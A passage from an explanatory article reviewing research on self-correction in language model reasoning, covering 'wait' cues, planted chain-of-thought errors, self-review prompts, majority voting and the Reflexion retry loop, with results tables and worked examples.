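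Their detector for such moments fired on only 1.79% of samples.

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen 2.5 model on maths, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a car. They also trained a larger Qwen model and a Llama model on maths, and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on maths for comparison. The three trained models produced more than a million responses in total.

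| Model and task | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, maths | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
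| DeepSeek-R1, maths | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

For the small Qwen model, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also pooled all three tasks and found an accuracy of 2.57% for responses with a shift and 16.44% for those without. This comparison is misleading because it largely reflects which task a response came from. Rush Hour supplied about 83% of the responses with a shift but only about 41% of those without, and the model solved almost none of its puzzles either way. Without Rush Hour, accuracy works out to roughly 15% with a shift and 28% without. The pooled gap's p-value, below 10⁻¹¹⁹⁸, rules out chance but doesn't correct for the mixture of tasks.

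On crosswords, accuracy was 10.5 points higher with a shift in one of the paper's analyses and 6.2 points lower in another, though both appear to use the same 83,200 responses. Shifts were rare, and neither analysis found a statistically significant effect after controlling for the clue.

The DeepSeek-R1 row also calls for caution. The main results give a shift rate of 4.96%, but the text gives 0.00% to 0.25%, depending on how random the sampling was. An average can't be higher than all the values that go into it, so these figures can't both describe the same responses. GPT-4o has a smaller mismatch of the same kind, with 2.51% in the main results and 0.88% to 2.21% in the text.

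DeepSeek-R1 also scored far below its usual level. The maths prompt set a limit of 750 tokens. In Kang and colleagues' data, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,241 tokens before its first answer on the same 500 problems, and eventually got 98.4% of them right. A model that stays within 750 tokens has little room to change its approach. The prompts also included an instruction to reconsider if a check failed, and the crossword prompt supplied the sentence to begin with, so these shifts weren't entirely spontaneous.

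### Hard problems can cause both doubt and failure

On maths, all five models were less accurate when they changed approach, but the change may not have caused the errors. A hard problem makes a wrong answer likely, and it may also make a model more likely to write "wait". The two would then occur together even if the word had no effect.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's data allow a partial test, because each model answered the same problem many times. In the small Qwen model, maths responses with a shift were 18 points less accurate than those without. When a regression compared responses to the same problem, the gap fell to about 8 points. More than half of the difference therefore came from which problems provoked a shift.

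The remaining 8 points may still come from selection. One of two responses to the same problem can take a wrong turn early on. If that wrong turn leads the model to write "wait", it explains both the doubt and the wrong answer, and the response might have done no better without the doubt. The accuracy gap between responses with and without a shift was smaller when the model was already uncertain. It was 7 points in the fifth of maths responses with the highest average entropy and 23 points in the rest, with shifted responses less accurate in both groups.

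Models seem to change their method more on hard problems and to repeat or confirm finished answers more on easy ones, so a simple count of "wait" would mix two behaviours. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) found an average of 0.32 substantial revisions per problem during reasoning on AIME 2024, the harder set, and 0.03 on Math500. Kang and colleagues found that most models gave more candidate answers on the easier set. Magistral Small, for example, averaged 9.3 on Math500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024.

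### Adding and removing doubt

A better test is to change the words and let the model continue. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked examples. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they added "Wait" to the chain so that it would continue. On AIME 2024 this raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, a difference of two questions out of 30.

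d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran a much larger test with the small Qwen model. After each response, they queried the model again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On crosswords it barely changed, going from 9.7% to 10.2%.

Any correction in this second pass was prompted rather than spontaneous, because a program added the cue to every response, right or wrong. The model didn't have to detect an error first. It also got another attempt and more tokens, which might have helped even without the cue, especially under a tight token limit.

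In maths, the second pass made 50,574 wrong answers right, but it also made 23,500 right answers wrong. It changed about 23% of the initially wrong answers and about 23% of the initially right ones. Accuracy rose only because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. In the formula above, c and b were nearly equal, and at those rates the same cue would lower the accuracy of any model that is right much more than half the time.

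Kim and colleagues found more encouraging results. They took failed maths attempts by two standard Qwen models, cut them off partway through and let the models continue, with or without a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?". The phrases didn't indicate where the error was, but adding them recovered around 15% of the failed attempts. The benefit was clearest near the end of a chain, where almost none of the attempts cut off 90% of the way through recovered without a phrase. Because the experiment used only failed attempts, it didn't measure how often the phrases would have led the models to abandon right answers.

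When Kim and colleagues stopped two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from writing nine words associated with doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", accuracy fell by around 10%. The models sometimes expressed doubt in other words instead, so this drop may understate the effect of removing doubt.

The researchers then trained models on 800 of their own correct solutions, which the models had written when told not to express doubt. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The instruction may also have made the chains shorter or simpler, so the missing doubt may not explain the whole drop.

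Kim and colleagues also looked for unprompted corrections, using GPT-5 to find responses that took a wrong path, corrected it and ended with the right answer. They found between 622 and 755 in each of four reasoning models, but no more than 44 in any of six standard models. Most corrections followed a visible problem, such as a contradiction, but in the reasoning models 22% to 35% came from doubt alone. Such doubt could matter because many failed chains in the standard models drifted away from the answer without an obvious contradiction.

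On average, only about 24% of these unprompted doubts occurred in a chain that had gone wrong. The rate ranged from 15.8% in Qwen3-14B to 37.3% in the smaller of the two DeepSeek-based models, and larger models didn't do better. Kim and colleagues argue that an unreliable signal is still better than none. That depends on false positives doing little harm, which is true if the model confirms a right answer and moves on, apart from the extra tokens it uses.

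### Better ideas that models drop

Most of the models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and the problems were mainly maths. Guo and colleagues tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 400 rebus puzzles in Chinese and English. A rebus represents a word or phrase through pictures, similar-sounding words or the arrangement of characters, so solving one often means reinterpreting a clue.

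All eleven models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max started at 50.0% accuracy and finished at 58.4%, after correcting 22.8% of its wrong answers and changing 5.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. Kimi K3 started at 52.5% but corrected only 11.8% of its wrong answers and gained 2.8 points.

These comparisons cover only responses in which both a first and a final answer were visible, and those can be unrepresentative. Doubao 2.1 Pro got 86.4% of such responses right but only 41.2% of all the puzzles. The average length of the visible reasoning also varied, from 105 characters for GPT-5.6 Sol to more than 19,000 for Kimi K3. The shortest texts are probably summaries or fragments, which could omit many changes of answer.

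Guo and colleagues also tracked whether models kept the improvements they made while reasoning. They scored each stage of a chain on whether the preferred answer was right, how much of the necessary evidence the model had found, and whether the answer fitted that evidence. A stage could therefore score higher than the one before it without containing the right answer. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 60.2% of the improvements were missing from the later reasoning. Doubao 2.1 Pro had the highest rate, losing 653 of 1,084.

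Even among chains that explicitly identified a conflict between an answer and the clues, 32.7% to 66.9% continued without an effective revision. These figures depend on fine judgements about what counts as a change. When Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5 labelled the same 50 chains, they agreed 89.7% of the time on whether a substantial revision had occurred, but agreed less on the individual revisions.

A model may keep a wrong answer partly because its earlier reasoning is still in the context. Guo and colleagues took chains of thought in which a Qwen model had identified a conflict while favouring a wrong answer. They had the model continue with either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer in 56.7% of cases with the earlier reasoning and 25.0% without it. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the figures were 47.7% and 9.1%.

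Models that gave up a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. Removing the earlier reasoning raised the share of correct answers only from 10.0% to 18.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 11.4% to 15.9% for Qwen 3.8 Max. It also led to more errors in comparison cases where the model had been right.

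## What happens when one written step is wrong?

Small error rates compound over a long chain. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, a chain of 20 steps is free of errors about 67% of the time, because 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. If the model also catches and repairs half of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls to 1% per step, and 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. For n steps, an error rate e and a share c of errors caught:

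P(no unrepaired error) = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

Over 100 steps, catching half the errors raises the figure from 13% to 37%.

This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that the model catches each one independently. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads a question may get several steps wrong for the same reason. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more chains free of errors than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which the model replaces a right step with a wrong one. An error-free chain matters only to the extent that an unrepaired error would spoil the answer. Researchers test this by planting errors and observing the effect on the answer.

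### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Lanham and colleagues ran an early set of these tests in 2023, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains for each question, and the chains averaged four sentences.

In the truncation test, each chain was cut off after every sentence, and the model's answer at each cut was compared with its answer after the full chain. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

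Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in the reasoning. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model wrote the rest of the chain from there. In one AQuA question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The researchers give this as an example of the model picking the option closest to its wrong result, although 7.2% was slightly closer. Planted mistakes changed the answer most often on AQuA and the LogiQA logic questions, and least often on the easiest science questions.

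In the paraphrasing test, another model reworded the start of the chain without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of the chain probably didn't come from information hidden in its exact wording.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, dependence also fell as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies little on a chain of thought when it can confidently predict the answer without one.

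When a planted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, this test can't show whether the model corrected the mistake or ignored it. The researchers also asked for the final answer in a new turn, which gave the model another chance to work it out from the question.

### Making the model continue from an error

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* removes the extra turn and examines how the model gets past the error, using a method called continuation-based causal testing. The experiment starts with a chain of at least three steps that led Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, to the right answer. A program changes one step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from the altered text.

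For example, a chain might state that a shopper with 5 apples buys 3 more, for a total of 8. The program changes this to 7 more apples and a total of 12. The model can then continue in three ways:

- **Silent bypass:** it writes that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7.
- **Explicit correction:** it writes that the problem gave 3, not 7, and arrives at 8.
- **Error propagation:** it carries the 12 forward and gives a wrong answer.

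On GSM8K, the program changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Claude Haiku helped sort the 21,238 continuations.

| Gemma 2 9B | Accuracy before the edit | Silent bypass | Explicit correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
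| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K, the model nearly always recovered from planted errors and almost never commented on them. On BIG-Bench Hard, two in five planted errors ended in a wrong answer. Across all the tasks, early errors propagated more often, at 33.5% for those planted a quarter of the way through and 22.5% for those planted three-quarters of the way through.

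*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* concludes that the chain has little influence on the answer when a task is easy, but becomes "load-bearing", meaning the answer depends on it, as tasks get harder for the model. The paper argues that both cases are a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain, the second because the model may follow an error before anyone can step in.

### Is it the difficulty or the kind of error?

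GSM8K was the easiest of the three sets and the only one with numerical edits, so the first comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of edit type. The researchers therefore tested both kinds of edit on both GSM8K and multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task.

| Share of planted errors that propagated | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edit | 3.9% | 64.5% |
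| Text edit | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Numerical errors propagated 16 times as often on the harder task. Adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it. On multistep arithmetic, numerical errors propagated 46 percentage points more often than false statements. The propagation rate for false statements was only 12 points higher on the harder task. A wrong number enters the calculation directly, whereas a model can ignore a false statement and go on calculating.

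The paper's headline statistic is much more lopsided. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained deviance and the kind of edit for 0.8%. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits the data, and explained deviance is the reduction from adding predictors. The 98.8% is therefore a share of that reduction, not of all the variation in outcomes. A calculation from the published rates suggests that the predictors together removed only about 11% of the total deviance, assuming the regression treated each continuation separately. Most of the variation in whether an error propagates is therefore unexplained by the regression.

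The regression also included only numerical edits at the highest difficulty level. It therefore attributed the full 64.5% propagation rate on multistep arithmetic to difficulty, even though false statements on the same task propagated only 18.6% of the time.

Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because every subject has the same question format and the same kinds of edit. In high-school psychology, where Gemma got 93% of questions right, 7.5% of planted errors propagated. In college mathematics, where it got 36% right, 52.2% propagated.

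A wrong answer after a planted error doesn't prove that the model followed the error. A model that can barely solve a problem might fail after any change to its chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* measured the share of words introduced by the edit that reappeared in the continuation. The share was higher when the answer was wrong, but on BIG-Bench Hard it was only 1.7%, compared with 0.8% when the model bypassed the error.

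### Does a bypassed error mean the chain is unused?

Whether a continuation is classed as a bypass or a correction depends heavily on the instructions given to the judge. When Claude Haiku re-judged the continuations that reached the right answer, using four versions of the prompt, the share classed as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In one borderline case, the planted step claimed that "not(True)" is true, and the model then calculated with the right value, false, without comment. Under the main prompt, this counts as a correction, but human annotators counted it as a bypass.

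Two annotators independently labelled 500 continuations. Of the 119 that the paper had classed as corrections, they labelled 86 as bypass, so the correction rates for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high.

Changing the judge's prompt could not have changed the propagation rates, because the researchers re-judged only continuations not labelled as propagating the error. The annotators did agree with each other on every case of propagation. They also found that on BIG-Bench Hard, the program that extracted answers sometimes mistook a stray letter "A" for the model's choice. A random sample of 25 continuations from that dataset had 11 propagated errors (44%) by the paper's labels and 6 (24%) by the annotators' count. On MMLU, the annotators counted 4 of 27. The datasets stay in the same order, but the samples are too small to be sure of the gap between these two.

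A high bypass rate also doesn't show that the model ignores its chain. The question and all the correct steps before the edit are still in the context. In the apples example, the model can detect the wrong 7 by comparing it with the 3 in the question. If the edit comes three-quarters of the way through, the model may rely on the earlier steps and disregard only the one that conflicts with them. The test measures how much one wrong step affects the answer when the context also contains correct information.

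An experiment on stored memory suggests how much that information could matter. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted records in the memory of agents that answer questions about earlier dialogue and images. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another record or a saved image did. Memory records aren't reasoning steps, so this is only an analogy. A closer test would remove the facts from the question after the model had copied them into its chain, then corrupt the copy.

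### Errors in the chains of reasoning models

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* repeated the test on two more small models, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason using output from DeepSeek-R1.

| Share of planted errors that propagated | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
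| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks before any edits, and more of the errors planted in its reasoning propagated. The DeepSeek model was also less accurate than Gemma, but far fewer errors propagated on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The paper attributes this to self-checking learned during reasoning training.

The rates may also be low because of where the researchers made their edits. This model writes a long chain between tags, then a shorter explanation in numbered steps. The researchers edited the numbered steps, which the model usually writes after it has worked out its answer. If the long chain stayed in the context, the model could read the answer there. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about errors in the long chain.

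von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did edit the long chains. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on maths, science and logic problems. At five points between 10% and 90% of the way through a correct chain, they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inventing a mathematical fact or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from each altered chain eight times.

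The models usually recovered. In most conditions, on nearly every problem, at least five of the eight continuations were right. Larger models recovered better, and early changes did more harm than late ones. However, recovering from noise or false steps sometimes made the chain more than three times as long.

Paraphrasing harmed these models more than it had in the 2023 tests. Von Recum and colleagues found that it reduced expressions of doubt such as "let me check", shortened the chains and lowered accuracy. The 2023 model's chains were about four sentences long and probably contained few such phrases to lose. The result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that reasoning models do worse when they can't write words like "wait".

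These recovery rates are for problems that all nine models had already solved, so models may recover less often on problems near the limit of their ability. In a harder version of the task, a model has to find the first mistake in someone else's chain. For multistep arithmetic, von Recum and colleagues report that GPT-4 found it 44.0% of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it 91.0% of the time. Reasoning training may not explain the whole improvement, since the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-30B both scored about 76%.

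### The same error in a user's message

A model may have the knowledge to fix an error and still leave it alone. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version the model's own reply already contains the error, for example "The answer is 3" in response to 1 + 1, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model starts a new reply. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

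blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On maths word problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the right answer 88.4% of the time when the user made the error and 32.8% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore 1 − 0.328/0.884, or about 63%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The gap appeared even on trivial questions that the models could clearly answer.

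Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common datasets of example replies, the typical reply contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models marketed as reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

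With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own text. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, it recovered from 79.3%, nearly as many as the 89.4% it recovered from with reasoning on. But every reply in this test contained an error, so unlike d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiment, it could not show whether the added cue also makes the model change right answers to wrong ones.

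The two versions differ in where the error appears as well as who made it. The model has a whole new reply to work on the problem when the error is in the user's message, but when it's in the model's own text, the reply may already look finished and the most likely next token may be the one that ends it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position in the conversation.

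In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and told the model to audit its work. In some conditions they also added an exact copy of the claim and varied its label, presenting it as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. They counted a correction only when the model named the claim and rejected it.

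The copy significantly raised the correction rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. On maths problems, with 30 trials in each condition, Llama 3.3 70B never corrected the claim when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when a copy appeared as a memory. The calculator label raised that model's rate to only 3%. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B made a correction 77% of the time without a copy and didn't improve significantly with one.

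Chen and colleagues conclude that the failure to correct comes largely from the label. But their baseline contained the claim only once, while the other conditions repeated it on its own, which also shows the model what to check. In a follow-up with one model, setting the claim apart with brackets or tags that named no role accounted for part of the increase. Repeating the claim also helped models mention errors more than it helped them answer correctly, because they often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Silent bypass therefore also occurs in models much larger than Gemma 2 9B.

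The models adopted the false claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time, but they stopped resisting it when given a single instruction to trust it without checking.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of these experiments plant an error in a chain that was going well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, which left 86% of the GSM8K questions and 58% of those from BIG-Bench Hard. The planted error therefore usually contradicted something the model had already got right. When a model makes its own mistake, however, it may lack the knowledge to notice it.

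Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If 2% of steps contain an error the model has missed, and it catches a tenth of those when shown its work again, the chance of an error-free 20-step chain rises from 67% to only about 70%. Catching half would raise it to 82%.

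This may also explain why training on corrections reduced the blind spot Tsui found but didn't help models fix their own wrong answers in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Training can teach a model to use knowledge it already has, which is enough to correct an error inserted into easy arithmetic but not to solve a problem the model has misunderstood.

Natural errors may become harder to fix as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model. It suggests that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so the errors they do make are deeper. The comparison covers only a few models, from different developers, but it is a reason not to use recovery from a changed digit to estimate how often a capable model will find its own mistakes.

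## Does reviewing a failed attempt improve the next one?

A model that reviews its own finished answer without outside evidence of an error has to find any mistake with the same network that made it. Tests, graders and other evaluators can provide that evidence, and most of the large gains in this research depend on it.

### Feedback from the same model

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model in three roles. The model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and then rewrites it, with a separate prompt for each role. The program keeps all the earlier answers and feedback in the context:

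y_{t+1} = M(refining prompt, x, y₀, fb₀, …, y_t, fb_t)

Here M is the model, x the task, y_t the answer after t rounds and fb_t the feedback on that answer. Feedback and revision repeat for up to four rounds. In one example, the model first wrote a function that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback described the loop as slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, which the model then used.

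The gains varied widely across seven tasks. When judges compared GPT-4's dialogue responses, they chose the refined version 74.6% of the time. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. But on grade-school maths, its accuracy only rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's didn't change. A second draft of a dialogue response can be more engaging even if the first had no errors, whereas correcting a maths answer requires the model to find a specific mistake. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the maths gain rose to more than 5 points.

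Finding the mistake also seems to be harder than acting on good feedback. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed refinements from the maths and code-optimisation tasks. In 33%, the feedback gave the wrong location for the error, and in 61% it suggested the wrong fix. Only 6% failed because the model misapplied good feedback.

### Reviews with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review under two conditions. In one, the program checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the review once the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

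| Accuracy | No review | Review, stopping on the answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Letting a model retry until its answer matches the answer key can raise accuracy a lot without any reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the four remaining options after each wrong answer, and then among the last three if it was wrong again, it would have corrected half of its errors. Its accuracy would have reached 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it got by reviewing.

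GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA without the answer key was probably due in large part to the prompt, which told it to "find problems with your answer". In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems, it again calculated $2.50 a day, but then multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50.

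More neutral wording did less damage. Huang and colleagues tested three prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, telling it in one that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". After one round, its GSM8K score had fallen from 91.5% to between 88.0% and 91.0%. They used only 200 questions for this model, so the smallest drop amounts to one question. The results are good evidence that unaided review didn't help these models, but weaker evidence that it must do harm. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a newer prompt, which includes an instruction to keep the original logic if the critique finds no errors.

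A badly worded first prompt can also make a review look useful. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that review raised coverage of the given words from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% without a review and fell to 75.1% with one.

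### When a review pays for itself

The earlier formula for re-checking also applies here. Let p be the accuracy before the review, a the repair rate among wrong answers and b the damage rate among right ones:

gain = (1 − p)a − pb

Suppose a model gets 75% of answers right at first (p = 0.75), and reviewing them corrects 20% of the wrong answers (a = 0.2) but spoils 10% of the right ones (b = 0.1). Out of 100 answers, the review on average corrects 5 of the 25 wrong ones and spoils 7.5 of the 75 right ones. Accuracy therefore falls by 2.5 percentage points, even though the model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

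The review breaks even when (1 − p)a = pb. Dividing both sides by b(1 − p) gives the condition:

a / b = p / (1 − p)

For review to help, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate at 75% accuracy, 9 times at 90%, and 19 times at 95%. Equivalently, accuracy (p) must be below a / (a + b), where a is the repair rate and b is the damage rate. That limit is two-thirds in this example. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this makes review especially risky for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

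GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell 6.5 points from 95.5% after two rounds of review. By the formula, review spoiled at least 6.8% of its right answers, and more if it also repaired some wrong ones. If review stops once an answer matches the answer key, it can't spoil right answers, so b is zero and the gain is (1 − p)a, which can't be negative.

Newer models can still replace right answers with wrong ones. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) took 20 correct answers from each of several models and asked "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 did this for 4 of its 20 answers, while the models the paper calls compliant never did. A critique that didn't claim the answer was wrong caused no such changes in GPT-5.2 or GPT-4 Turbo. But with only 20 cases, zero changes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

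Guo and colleagues measured how often Qwen 3.8 Max, re-checking its answers within its chains of thought on rebus puzzles, corrected wrong answers and how often it changed right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, re-checking helps only if the starting accuracy is below about 79%. It raised the model's accuracy on those puzzles, but the same rates would lower its score on a test where it was already 90% accurate.

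### A vote over the same number of samples

A review uses extra calls to the model, and a program could spend those calls on new attempts instead. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a simple way to do this. The program samples m chains of thought for the same question, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer:

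ŷ = the answer y that maximises the number of samples i with y_i = y

Self-consistency, or majority voting, samples several chains of thought for the same question and picks the most common final answer. This estimates which answer has the highest total probability across all the chains the model could write. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

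*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can work even when most chains are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer will win a large enough vote. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues note that voting needs answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't directly apply to essays.

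Comparing review with a vote is a fair way to test whether the review itself adds anything, although voting isn't self-correction. Huang and colleagues used this comparison to assess multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where a single response was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate |
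|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate was better than a single answer, but worse than a vote over the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from having several samples to choose from, and that debate is a less effective way of choosing than voting. Madaan and colleagues compared Self-Refine with four plain samples from ChatGPT, and people still preferred the refined output to all four. However, that comparison measured human preference, on which refinement had already done well.

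### Reflexion's loop

In Reflexion, the method introduced by Shinn and colleagues, a review leads to a completely new attempt. The system has five parts:

1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt, often with no more than a pass or a fail.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it and the verdict, and writes a lesson about what went wrong.
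4. The program adds the lesson to a memory buffer, which holds between one and three lessons.
5. The actor tries again with the buffer in its context.

The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the program runs out of tries. Only the added text and chance can make a new attempt differ from the last one.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The actor's first attempt is `sorted(numbers)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the second item from the end. For programming tasks, the model also writes up to six unit tests. One test expects 2 from the list [3, 1, 2], and the function passes. Another expects 4 from [5, 5, 4], but the function returns 5.

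The model then writes a lesson: "Sorting kept both copies of 5, so the second item from the end was a duplicate. Remove duplicates before sorting." On the retry, the actor's context contains the old code, the test results and this lesson, and it writes `sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`. Both tests pass and the program submits the function. The function counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's hidden tests, which never appear in the model's context.

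This loop can go wrong in two ways. If the model hadn't tested a list with duplicates, the faulty function would have passed. If it had written a test that wrongly expected 5 from [5, 5, 4], it would have rejected a correct function and then written a lesson about an error that didn't exist.

### What Reflexion achieved

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on programming, household tasks and factual questions, with different evaluators. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% on the first attempt and 91.0% with Reflexion. The evaluator here was a set of tests that the model wrote itself, so Reflexion did not use the correct solutions.

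ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. A GPT-3 agent attempted 134 of these tasks up to 12 times each. If the agent kept repeating an action with the same result, or took more than 30 actions, the program stopped the attempt and asked the agent for a lesson. With these lessons, the agent eventually completed 130 tasks. A baseline agent that retried failed tasks without lessons stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts, and its completion rate was 22 percentage points lower.

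Some of this gain came from remembering where things were. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that also had the lamp on it, then looked for a lamp elsewhere and failed. The lesson included the lamp's location, desk 1, and the agent went straight there on the next attempt. The room was the same each time, but an agent without the lesson had to search it again.

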